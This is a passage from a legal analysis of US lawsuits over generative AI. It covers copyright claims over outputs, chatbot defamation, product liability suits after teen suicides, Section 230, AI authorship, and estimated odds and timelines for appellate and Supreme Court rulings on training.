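| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 | 12 |

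Only *Bartz* and the GEMA case were faster than that median. The Times suit has already taken twice as long, and the Ross suit took more than three times as long. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because these six cases are prominent and the earlier median includes several quick rulings on injunctions.

Court calendars also omit some of the most important rulings. ChatGPT Is Eating the World correctly predicted from trial judges' schedules that no new American fair use ruling on AI would come before 2026. But those schedules could not show when the Third Circuit would decide the Ross appeal, because appeals courts set no public deadlines for their opinions. The Third Circuit ruled 110 days after the hearing.

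## How far have the cases about AI outputs got?

Cases about AI outputs fall under copyright law when a picture or text copies someone's work, defamation law when an output contains a false statement about a person, and product liability and negligence law when a conversation leads to injury. A smaller set of suits, against the Copyright Office, concerns who owns what a model makes. Only one of these cases, about ownership, has reached the Supreme Court, which in March 2026 declined to hear it.

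### Who makes the copy?

A subscriber asks an image generator for a Star Wars character, and the program draws one. Whoever makes an unlicensed copy is a direct infringer, even without meaning to break the law. The subscriber requested the picture, but the company's model supplied the character's appearance. If a court decides that the subscriber made the copy, the company can be liable only for the subscriber's infringement. The company is vicariously liable if it could have stopped the copying and profited directly from it. Under the Cox test, it is contributorily liable only if it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) notes that Cox escaped liability even though it had received over 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers.

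Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 on all these theories. In their complaint, which Mishcon de Reya summarises, they call the image generator "a virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. Midjourney replied that its platform is a tool for its users' expression and only follows their instructions. In Disney and Midjourney's *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), a planning document for the judge, the studios accuse Midjourney of blaming subscribers for its own conduct and argue that it would be liable as a secondary infringer in any case.

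Midjourney can draw on a 2008 Second Circuit ruling about a cable company's remote video recorder, which held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. That precedent doesn't bind courts in California, and the comparison is imperfect, because a recorder stores a programme that already exists while a generator adds details the user didn't type. The studios made this point in a parallel suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo, alleging that its outputs included backgrounds, costumes and accessories that weren't in the prompt.

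Suing over outputs also weakens the developers' best defence, which is that training is transformative. Judges have accepted this partly because the models in those cases did not reproduce the books. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that the studios' approach may undercut that argument, but could let Midjourney invoke a law that protects platforms from liability for users' infringement. Midjourney has already complained that the studios never used its procedure for taking down infringing pictures. That protection was written for sites that store what users upload, so Midjourney would have to persuade a judge that a picture generated by its own model counts as a user's material.

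The case is still at the evidence stage. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos used to train its models from version 4 to version 8, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). In July Midjourney had asked for judgment on the contributory claim, and the motion was still pending in the autumn. The studios responded that the motion did not cover their vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). So the suit will continue even if Midjourney wins the motion.

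A similar challenge failed in the MiniMax case in May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios alleged that MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with AI-made images of their characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld found that these allegations, if true, were enough to show that MiniMax had encouraged infringement. He also let the direct infringement claims go ahead. The ruling was only on a motion to dismiss, so fair use is still undecided.

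### What remains of the claims against OpenAI

Cox ended the contributory infringement claims against OpenAI, which Judge Stein had allowed to proceed in March 2025 under the older rule based on knowledge. The New York Times dropped its claim in June 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) calls this unsurprising, since most such suits against AI companies had relied on knowledge. The music publishers suing Anthropic had already dropped theirs.

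The Times tried to replace it with a claim that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, which sounds like a service "tailored to" infringement. Stein refused in August because the newspaper had no good reason for asking so late, and he did not decide whether the theory works. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes orders that permanently end the news publishers' older claims. The publisher Ziff Davis may still refile its claims over newer models, including GPT-5.

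That leaves direct infringement, where the two sides disagree about how often ChatGPT copies. The Times's complaint included 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, continued it almost word for word. OpenAI said that getting them took tens of thousands of attempts. In September 2026 OpenAI told the judge that it had found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). In the authors' suits, OpenAI put the rate at no more than 0.00007% of logs, usually a few dozen words at a time, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

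Twenty-four conversations in 20 million is about one in 830,000. A low rate helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT does not replace a newspaper subscription, which matters for the fourth fair use factor. It helps less against a claim over a particular copied article, because the law does not exempt rare infringement.

Many more AI answers summarise works than recite them, and the law on summaries is less clear. In April 2025 Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT's summaries were unlawful abridgments of its articles. That October he let novelists proceed with their claims after comparing ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* with the book. The two rulings are compatible because copyright protects a novelist's plot and characters but not the facts in a news report. But in November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let news publishers proceed with claims that summaries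 by Cohere, another AI developer, followed their articles too closely. Stein's pending summary judgment decision could be the first ruling on the merits of such claims in a major American case, if he rules on the outputs separately from the training.

### Why the record labels sued over training instead

The labels' suits against the music generators Suno and Udio are, for now, mostly about training rather than outputs. American copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so a new recording that imitates a singer does not infringe it, however close the likeness. Universal and Sony told the court that they do not currently claim that Suno's outputs infringe, unless the evidence shows that the outputs "recapture" parts of their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026).

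Songwriters and music publishers have a better claim over outputs, because copyright in a composition covers new recordings of the same tune or lyrics. Eight Mile Style, which co-publishes Eminem's songs, added 108 AI-made tracks to its suit against Suno in November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. The musician Jason Isbell and others are suing Suno under state publicity and biometric data laws, without a copyright claim.

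Settlements also keep shrinking the labels' suits. By the end of August 2026, one of the three major labels had settled with Suno and two with Udio, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). Judge Saylor wants to rule quickly on whether Suno's training was fair use, and refused to let the labels add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case, so they filed a second suit. Even so, the deadline for summary judgment motions in the first suit has moved from August 2026 to January 2027 and then to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The summary judgment hearing in the visual artists' suit against Midjourney and other image generators is later still. It is now on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026),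 so the trial can't start in April 2027 as scheduled.

### Defamation without a speaker

State law governs defamation, but the Constitution sets a minimum level of fault that plaintiffs must prove. A public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, a standard called "actual malice". States can let private people win by proving less, usually carelessness, but must require some fault. Both standards assume that a person decided to make the statement. But a language model generates text by predicting likely words, and usually nobody at the company sees a sentence before the user does.

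*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American case to reach a judgment on this problem. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented a different one, in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling its money. Riehl soon established that this was false and did not publish it. Walters sued in a Georgia state court that June, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment.

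The judge had several reasons, each sufficient alone. A reader in Riehl's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and had the real complaint, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice, and had suffered no harm he could recover for. He argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew could make mistakes, but she thought this would make the company liable for any error, however careful it had been.

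Under the opposite rule, where fault requires an employee who knew about the particular sentence, a developer would almost never be liable, even for a falsehood that thousands of people read. A company that has received a complaint is easier to blame. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, said that Meta's chatbot kept linking him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol after he had told the company this was false. He sued Meta in April 2025 and settled that August, so no judge ruled on the argument. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft after its search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist, and his case went to private arbitration.

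Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has stronger facts than Walters had. It sued Google in March 2025 over an AI-written summary at the top of search results that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Ordinary customers could see the summary, and Wolf River says some cancelled contracts because of it. But a 1985 Minnesota precedent can require a company suing the media over a matter of public interest to prove actual malice, while a private person would need to prove only negligence. A company in another state might therefore face an easier test over the same kind of summary.

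### Chatbots as dangerous products

Cases about injured users concern what a company must do to make a chatbot safe. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A design is defective if, for instance, a safer alternative was available and the risks outweighed the benefits. A plaintiff can also claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of a known danger. If the court doesn't consider the chatbot a product, the plaintiff can claim negligence instead.

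Product liability law fits software awkwardly. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against readers who had sued the publisher of a mushroom guide after relying on it and becoming seriously ill. The court held that product liability covers objects, not the ideas in a book. Developers can argue that a chatbot's words are like the guide's contents. Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over design decisions, such as a lack of age checks or a personality built to keep users talking.

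Judge Anne Conway accepted that distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and kept Google, which had close ties to the company, in the suit.

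The company had also argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, or at least its users' right to receive it. Courts have often dismissed suits that blamed a song, film or game for a suicide or a crime on First Amendment grounds. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count, but the company could still raise the defence later in the case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, which ended the best prospect of an appeals ruling on the question.

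The suits against OpenAI are mainly in California. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a San Francisco state court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide for months. They argue that OpenAI rushed out a model designed to encourage emotional dependence, and are suing for product liability and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in November. The AI Beacon (2026) lists Raine, Shamblin, Lacey and DeCruise as the California cases with product liability claims over ChatGPT's outputs.

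These families may find it harder to prove causation than to show a defect. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the death, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The chat logs let both sides argue causation in unusual detail. It is more for a jury than an appeals court to decide whether a warning from the chatbot was enough or the software should have ended the conversation, so a verdict for either side could leave other families' cases undecided.

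### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider", so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

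A chatbot's maker looks like a provider under that definition, because its model composes the sentences. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much during a 2023 argument about YouTube's recommendations, when he used AI-written poetry as an example of content that goes beyond selecting what others have said. The Court decided that case without interpreting the statute. The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's instructions.

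Search summaries are the closest case. If Google's summary accurately repeated a false claim from a blog, Google could argue that the blogger provided the information. If no website contained the claim that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, the summary created the falsehood. So a court could protect some AI answers and not others, depending on what their sources contained.

The two leading cases did little to test whether Section 230 protects AI outputs. OpenAI won against Walters without needing it, and Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit. A company that calls a chatbot's words its own protected speech will also struggle to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided them. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning against TikTok in 2024, holding that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and so fell outside Section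 230. The statute would not help Midjourney or MiniMax, because it does not apply to federal copyright claims.

### Who owns what a model makes?

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in 2018 to register the copyright in a picture that he said his program had made on its own. He named the program as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and he sued its head, Shira Perlmutter, in Washington in June 2022. Judge Beryl Howell ruled against him in August 2023. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit affirmed in March 2025, reasoning that the Copyright Act is written throughout for human authors. For example, the Act bases the length of protection on the author's life and gives rights to the author's heirs.

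The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The appeals ruling therefore remains binding precedent only in the District of Columbia. In practice its effect is national, because all applicants deal with the Copyright Office, which follows the same rule.

More importantly, Thaler's claim was narrow. He had insisted that no human contributed, and the appeals court refused to consider his late argument that he was the author because he had built and run the program. Most people who use AI do contribute something. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, the Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the images. It holds that selecting and modifying material can count as authorship, but prompts alone do not.

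Jason Allen is challenging that position. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and says he entered at least 624 prompts before editing the result. The Office asked him to disclaim the parts that Midjourney had generated, and refused registration when he wouldn't. Allen sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024 and sought summary judgment the next year. He compares himself to the photographer whom the Supreme Court recognised as an author in 1884 for choosing the pose, costume and lighting, while the Office compares him to a patron who describes a painting to an artist. Any appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, and a ruling there would affect far more people than the ruling in Thaler's case did.

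### Speed, settlement and state law

The ownership question moved fastest, and the reasons are easy to see.

| Case | Filed | First merits ruling | Months | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler v. Perlmutter | Jun 2022 | Aug 2023 | 14 | Over: Supreme Court declined it after 45 months |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Jun 2023 | May 2025 | 23 | OpenAI won in a state trial court |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Dec 2023 | None by early Dec 2026 | More than 35 | Summary judgment motions pending |
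| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Oct 2024 | None | – | Settled after 15 months |
| Disney v. Midjourney | Jun 2025 | None by Oct 2026 | More than 15 | Evidence stage |

Thaler and the Copyright Office agreed on the facts, so the judge needed no witnesses. The Office also had no reason to settle, because it was defending a rule that it applies to everyone. Both points are true of Allen's suit too, so authorship is the question about AI outputs most likely to produce another appeals ruling rather than end in a settlement.

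Cases about copied outputs come next. Cox already sets a national rule on contributory liability, and a ruling from Judge Stein on direct infringement could be appealed to the Second Circuit. But many of these defendants can settle by taking a licence, as the music generators have done with most of the major labels. The pressure to settle is strongest in user harm cases, because a trial would put a child's messages in front of a jury. The Character.AI cases settled, as did Starbuck's defamation claim against Meta.

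Even a defamation or product liability case that is litigated to the end can't settle the law for the whole country, because these are state-law claims and each state's highest court has the last word on its own law. If the California Supreme Court decided in the Raines' favour that a chatbot is a product, a Florida judge could still disagree. A federal appeals court hearing such a claim only predicts how the state's highest court would rule, so the US Supreme Court would have no circuit split on federal law to resolve.

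Section 230 and the First Amendment are the exceptions because they are federal law, so a Supreme Court ruling on either would apply in every state. How soon an appeals court considers them depends partly on who wins in the trial court. If the judge accepts a Section 230 defence and dismisses the whole case, the plaintiff can appeal at once. If the judge rejects it, the company must usually wait for a final judgment to appeal, and it may settle before then.

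## When is a binding answer likely?

Fair use is federal law, so the Supreme Court could settle the training question for the whole country, which it can't do for most defamation and product liability claims. The only binding answer so far comes from the Third Circuit and concerns a search tool that generated no text. An appeals court precedent on training a generative model would matter to nearly every AI developer, as would a Supreme Court ruling on the same subject.

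A rough calculation gives about a 70% chance of the appeals precedent by the end of 2030. The chance of a Supreme Court ruling on generative training is about 11% by then and 31% by the end of 2032. Some of the inputs are court statistics and the rest are subjective estimates, which readers can replace with their own before multiplying again.

### How long trial courts and appeals courts take

The three circuits with the most advanced training cases work at different speeds. The table gives median times in months.

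| Trial court (circuit) | Complaint to civil trial, year to Sept 2025 | Complaint to civil trial, year to June 2026 | Notice of appeal to ruling | Complaint to appeals ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern New York (Second) | 34.5 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 37.2 |
| Delaware (Third) | 40.2 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 31.2 |
| Northern California (Ninth) | 38.9 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 32.3 |

The trial figures come from U.S. Courts' *Table T-3* and, for the later year, its *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which also covers the other circuits. The appeal figures come from U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. They are for whole circuits in the year to September 2025 and leave out criminal cases and prisoners' petitions.

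The trial medians are based on few cases. Northern California held only 38 civil trials in the earlier year, and its median fell by nine months between two overlapping periods. The median time to an appeals ruling in the Third Circuit is shorter than the median time to a trial in Delaware, probably because many appealed cases ended on a motion without a trial. The important question for the training cases is therefore whether the judge's summary judgment ruling can be appealed without waiting for a trial.

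Appeals have also slowed in the Second Circuit, which includes New York. The median time for all types of appeal there rose from 12.6 months in the year to June 2025, according to U.S. Courts, to 15.9 months a year later, according to its *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. The medians in the Third and Ninth Circuits barely changed, at 9.3 and 11.5 months.

Large copyright appeals take longer than the median of 11.7 months. On 17 June 2025, the Third Circuit agreed to hear Ross's appeal (Moreno, 2025, *3rd Circ. To Review AI Ruling In Fight Over Westlaw Data*), and it ruled 15 months later. In the Second Circuit, the HathiTrust, YouTube and Google Books rulings came 20, 21 and 23 months after the trial judges' decisions. A forecaster who used the median for the OpenAI cases would probably predict a ruling most of a year too early.

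### Getting the Supreme Court to take a case

The next stage, Supreme Court review, is the hardest to pass. In a study quoted by Bexis (2009), a lawyer's blog, the Court granted 0.9% of all petitions. That figure is too low for a case like Ross's because many petitions come from people who can't afford the filing fee, and these succeed much less often than petitions from parties who pay, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *Comparing Cert Stage OSG Efforts Under Obama and Trump* (2019).

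A better signal is whether the justices ask for the views of the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court. They do this 10 or 11 times a term, according to *No invitation necessary* (Elwood 2026). In the study that Bexis quotes, the Court granted 34% of the petitions on which it had asked for the government's views, and 42% of those filed by parties who paid the fee. The justices ask when they already find a case interesting, so the request itself doesn't make a petition stronger.

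The government's recommendation then matters even more. Empirical SCOTUS counted 53 such cases under President Obama and 41 in President Trump's first term, to May 2019. When Obama's solicitor general recommended taking a case, the Court did so 92% of the time, and it had not yet refused a case that Trump's had recommended. When the government advised against taking a case, the Court took it anyway 35% of the time under Obama and 8% under Trump. Elwood estimates that the Court follows the government's recommendation around 80% of the time overall.

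The government can also file a brief without an invitation. Solicitors general did this 18 times in the 32 years to January 2025, by Elwood's count, but the second Trump administration filed five such briefs on petitions in just over a year. Among the uninvited filings it has resolved, the Court did what the government wanted on 15 of 18 petitions (83%), but on only one of four emergency requests to suspend a ruling. The Justice Department has already backed OpenAI in the trial court, so an uninvited brief on a training case is quite possible.

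Disagreement between appeals courts helps a petition but doesn't guarantee a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* catalogued 106 circuit splits that arose or deepened in 2025, and a later edition, *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, lists 97 of them as still in place. The list covers only decisions that the service considered notable for Congress. The Supreme Court decides about 60 argued cases a term, some of which involve no split, so it couldn't resolve all of one year's splits in one term. This report has no reliable figure for the share of split petitions that succeed, but it must be well below 60%.

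### The Ross petition

Ross announced soon after the September ruling that it intended to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). After the Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 2 December, Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, confirmed the plan and said the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability, Faisal reports.

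The rehearing request moved the deadline for Ross's petition from 28 December 2026 to 2 March 2027. Under the Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026), a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, to about 1 May. The rules describe such extensions as "not favored", but Cox got one.

Once the petition is docketed, Thomson Reuters would have 30 days to oppose it, and the clerk must then wait at least 14 days before sending the papers to the justices. If Ross files on 2 March, the justices could consider the petition in late April or May and announce by the end of June 2027 whether they will hear the case. If they accept it, Ross's full brief is due within 45 days, according to a table of deadlines from the disability rights network NDRN (2019). The justices would hear the case in the term that starts in October 2027 and rule by about the end of June 2028.

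An extension might not delay that ruling. If Ross filed in May, the justices could accept the case after their summer recess and still decide it by mid-2028. According to SCOTUSblog, the average time from argument to decision rose from 85–90 days in the early 2000s to a recent peak of 122 days in the 2022–23 term, but the Court still finishes nearly all its argued cases by early July.

The ruling could be delayed by a year if the justices ask the solicitor general for the government's views. According to Project DISCO, a technology trade group's blog, the solicitor general takes three to six months or more to reply. The reply in the Cox case took six months. The Court fills its calendar for a term by about mid-January and usually holds cases it accepts after that until October. If the justices asked in June 2027 and the government replied in December, they could still hear the case in April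 2028. If they asked in October 2027, the reply would probably come too late, and the ruling would be delayed until mid-2029.

Ross's petition has clear weaknesses. No other appeals court has ruled on AI training, and none is likely to before mid-2027, so Ross can claim a conflict only with older cases about copied software. Bibas left most of the headnotes for a trial that hasn't happened, and the justices often prefer a finished case. They could also reasonably wait for a dispute about generative AI. In Ross's favour, this is the first appeals court ruling on AI training, and the government has a strong interest in the subject.

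| Stage | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ross files a petition | 95% | Two public statements |
| The Court accepts it | 26% | See below |
| The Court decides whether the training was fair use | 70% | Judgment: it could rule on another ground, or the parties could settle |

The 26% estimate is based on an assumed even chance that the justices ask for the government's view, as they did in Cox and in Oracle's dispute with Google. If they ask, the historical rate of 42% applies. If they don't, 10% is a guess, set well above the rate for all petitions because the case is important. So the overall chance is 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 10% = 26%.

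Multiplying the probabilities of the three stages gives about a 17% chance of a ruling in Ross (0.95 × 0.26 × 0.70). About four-fifths of that comes from the route through the government, and half of those rulings would probably not come until 2029. That leaves about a 10% chance of a ruling by the end of 2028.

The government may file a brief. A recommendation to take the case would raise the chance of acceptance to at least 90%, and a recommendation against would cut it to between 8% and 35%. The department's support for OpenAI doesn't indicate which it would recommend, because it could ask the Court either to correct the Third Circuit now or to wait for a case about generative AI.

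### The OpenAI cases

Judge Stein has had the summary judgment motions since September 2026. He could rule within months, but he took 13 months to decide OpenAI's first motion to dismiss, and he now has 56 outside briefs to consider.

Stein's ruling might not be immediately appealable. If he decides that training was fair use but leaves the claims over ChatGPT's answers for trial, the publishers will need either his permission for an early appeal or a final judgment on part of the case. In the Ross case, four months passed between the trial judge's ruling and the Third Circuit's agreement to hear the appeal. If Stein sends fair use to a jury, the appeal must wait for the verdict and post-trial motions.

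| Step | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein rules | Mar 2027 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2028 |
| Appeal begins | Jul 2027 | Nov 2027 | Jan 2029, after a trial |
| Second Circuit rules | Jul 2028 | Jul 2029 | Jan 2031 |
| Losing side files a petition | Oct 2028 | Nov 2029 | Jun 2031 |
| Supreme Court accepts | Jan 2029 | Feb 2030 | Jun 2032 |
| Supreme Court rules | By mid-2029 | By mid-2031 | By mid-2033 |

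The early dates assume that the appeal takes 12 months, about the median for a civil case, and that nobody asks for more time. The middle dates assume 20 months, as in the HathiTrust case. The late dates assume 24 months, plus a trial, a full extension for the petition and a request to the government.

The early and middle dates are one year apart for the Second Circuit but two years apart for the Supreme Court. In the middle column, the petition reaches the justices a few weeks after they have filled their calendar, so they don't hear the case until October 2030. A month's delay can therefore postpone a national answer by a year. The Court can skip the appeals stage in a case of urgent public importance, but a copyright dispute between companies is unlikely to qualify.

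### Multiplying the stages

The OpenAI cases have to pass five stages to produce a Supreme Court ruling on generative training.

| Stage | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least one group of plaintiffs doesn't settle | 75% | Forecasters put settlement of the Times suit at 32% to 53%, but authors and other publishers are also suing |
| The trial court rules on training | 90% | Both sides have asked for a ruling |
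| The Second Circuit sets a precedent on training | 85% | It could decide on a narrower ground or return the case for trial |
| The Supreme Court accepts the case | 55% | Judgment |
| The Supreme Court decides the training question | 85% | Judgment |

Each chance assumes that the case has passed the earlier stages. The product is 27%.

The 55% is the most debatable input. It is higher than the 26% for Ross because the OpenAI case concerns the most widely used chatbot and damages that could run to billions of dollars. The chance also depends on who wins in the Second Circuit. A victory for OpenAI would conflict at least partly with the Third Circuit's ruling, which would help the publishers' petition. If the publishers won, the two circuits would agree, and OpenAI's petition would have to rely on the importance of the issue and the government's support.

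A Supreme Court case could also come from outside Judge Stein's court. Authors could appeal the Meta ruling to the Ninth Circuit once the file-sharing claim is finished, and the suits against Google, Suno and the image generators are also proceeding. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three stages of the OpenAI case gives a 57% chance of an appeals court precedent. If the other suits together had an independent 57% chance, the chance of at least one precedent would be 1 − 0.43² ≈ 82%.

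The last two stages should apply only once. The same nine justices would consider whichever petition came first, and if the subject didn't interest them, a second case would do little to change that. So the chance of the Supreme Court ever ruling on generative training is 0.82 × 0.55 × 0.85 = 38%.

To turn this into dated probabilities, I assume that if such a ruling comes, there is a 10% chance that it comes by mid-2029, 20% in the year to mid-2030, 30% in the year to mid-2031, 20% in the year to mid-2032 and 20% later. For the appeals precedent, I assume a 25% chance that it comes by the end of 2028, rising to 85% by the end of 2030 and 100% by the end of 2032. These spreads are based on the early, middle and late dates for OpenAI.

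| By the end of | Appeals precedent on generative training | Supreme Court ruling in Ross | Supreme Court ruling on generative training | Either Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 10% | Under 1% | 10% |
| 2030 | 70% | 17% | 11% | 27% |
| 2032 | 82% | 17% | 31% | 43% |

The last column treats the two routes as independent, but they aren't fully independent. If the justices decided Ross in 2028, they might wait several years for lower courts to apply the ruling before taking a generative AI case, or they might take one quickly to clarify how far the ruling reaches. Depending on its reasoning, a ruling in Ross could also settle much of the generative AI question without a second case.

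For a company that operates nationally, the second column may matter more than the others. A Second Circuit precedent would bind the trial courts in New York, where many publishers are based, and would strongly influence settlement talks elsewhere.

### Which input matters most

The table starts from the 31% chance of a Supreme Court ruling on generative training by the end of 2032 and changes one input at a time to show where better information would help.

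| Input | Low value | High value | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court accepts a generative case | 30% | 80% | 17% to 45% |
| Ruling, if it comes, arrives by the end of 2032 | 50% | 95% | 19% to 36% |
| Some plaintiffs don't settle | 50% | 90% | 23% to 34% |
| Supreme Court decides the training question | 70% | 95% | 25% to 34% |
| Appeals court sets a precedent on training | 65% | 95% | 26% to 33% |

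A binding answer depends most on the justices' willingness to take a case. Settlement matters less than the forecasts for individual lawsuits might suggest, because with so many plaintiffs, it is much less likely that all of them will settle than that any given one will. That comparison leaves out unusual events, such as an industry-wide licensing deal, that could end most of the suits together.

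The forecast for the end of 2030 is most sensitive to how quickly a ruling arrives. Varying the assumed 30% chance that a ruling arrives by then from 10% to 60% moves the forecast from 4% to 23%. Varying the justices' willingness to take a case over the same range as before moves it only from 6% to 17%. The forecast for the end of 2028 depends almost entirely on Ross. It is 4% if the justices have a 10% chance of accepting that petition, and 18% if they have a 45% chance.

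### Checking the estimate against earlier disputes

The earlier technology cases provide a partial check. The five that ended in a Supreme Court decision took a median of 7.2 years from the complaint. The same interval from the Times's suit in December 2023 would put a decision in early 2031, close to the middle date in the OpenAI table. Four of the five took less than nine years, which for the Times would mean a decision by the end of 2032. That matches the 80% in the calculation. Two of the five, or 40%, took less than seven years, compared with the 30% assumed for the end of 2030.

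The estimated 38% chance that the Supreme Court ever rules on generative training also looks reasonable, since five of the twelve earlier disputes (42%) reached a Supreme Court ruling. This agreement is limited support because a list of famous disputes overstates the rate for copyright suits in general, although the AI cases are already famous too. With only five rulings, one more or one fewer would change the percentages considerably.

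If the Supreme Court refused to hear the OpenAI cases in February 2030, the Second Circuit's ruling would be final after about six years. That is between the 4.3-year median for cases that reached an answer and the 7.2-year figure that also accounts for cases that settled.

### What could end the wait early, or prevent an answer

Any one case is most likely to drop out through settlement. Ross could also settle with Thomson Reuters while its petition is pending, but that would probably leave the Third Circuit's precedent in place. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that parties who settle aren't ordinarily entitled to have the lower court's ruling vacated, so a developer unhappy with a precedent can't expect to remove it for the whole industry by settling.

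The Supreme Court could also take the Ross case without ruling on fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* describes one question in the appeal as whether a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's holding can be copyrighted. If it can't, Ross wins and no court has to decide whether its training was fair. Ritti and Whitford noted after the June hearing that the Third Circuit could decide the case on this narrower ground, but it didn't.

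The Court considers only the questions in the petition or fairly included in them, so Ross's lawyers could leave out originality and present the case purely as one about fair use. That would make it more attractive to justices who want to rule on AI, but Ross would give up what may be its easier way to win. Even the fair use question may be narrow. In the Third Circuit, it was about "internal use" of headnotes for a search engine whose outputs did not infringe, so an answer might give little guidance on a chatbot that sometimes recites articles.

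A petition can fail in less visible ways. The justices sometimes accept a case, find after argument that it is poorly suited to deciding the question, and dismiss it without a ruling. They can also hold a petition until they decide a related case, then send the case back to the lower court to reconsider. While Ross's petition is pending, either side can tell the justices about new developments, such as any ruling from Judge Stein in spring 2027. That ruling could make the issue look urgent or persuade the justices to wait for a better case.

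Congress could answer sooner than the courts. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training AI on their copyrighted work without consent. Unless both chambers pass it in the next four weeks, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Some legislators are following the litigation closely. Hendrix names Representatives Jamie Raskin and Jerrold Nadler in an account of the briefs in the OpenAI cases.

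The history of piano rolls and cable television suggests that Congress acts after an organised industry has clearly lost in court, and neither side has yet. Copyright owners won against Ross, and developers won on training in California, so both can still hope for more from judges than from a compromise bill. According to Axios, the Trump administration supports the developers' view of fair use, which makes a law requiring consent for training harder to pass before January 2029. Authors, publishers, studios and record companies would all oppose a law permitting training outright.

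A statute that decides whether training needs permission has perhaps a 5% chance of passing by the end of 2028 and a 10% chance by the end of 2032. If such a statute would settle the question before the justices could reach it, the 10% chance of one would lower the 31% estimate to about 28%. A clear defeat for either side in the Second Circuit would justify raising the estimate for legislation. A law that only required developers to disclose their training data is more likely, but it would leave fair use undecided.

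### What lawyers and others have predicted

Few lawyers or scholars have published a date for a national answer, and most predictions concern the next step. Morrison Foerster correctly expected no final answers in 2026. It also thought the number of AI copyright cases might peak that year, which nobody can check yet, though plaintiffs filed eight more in November.

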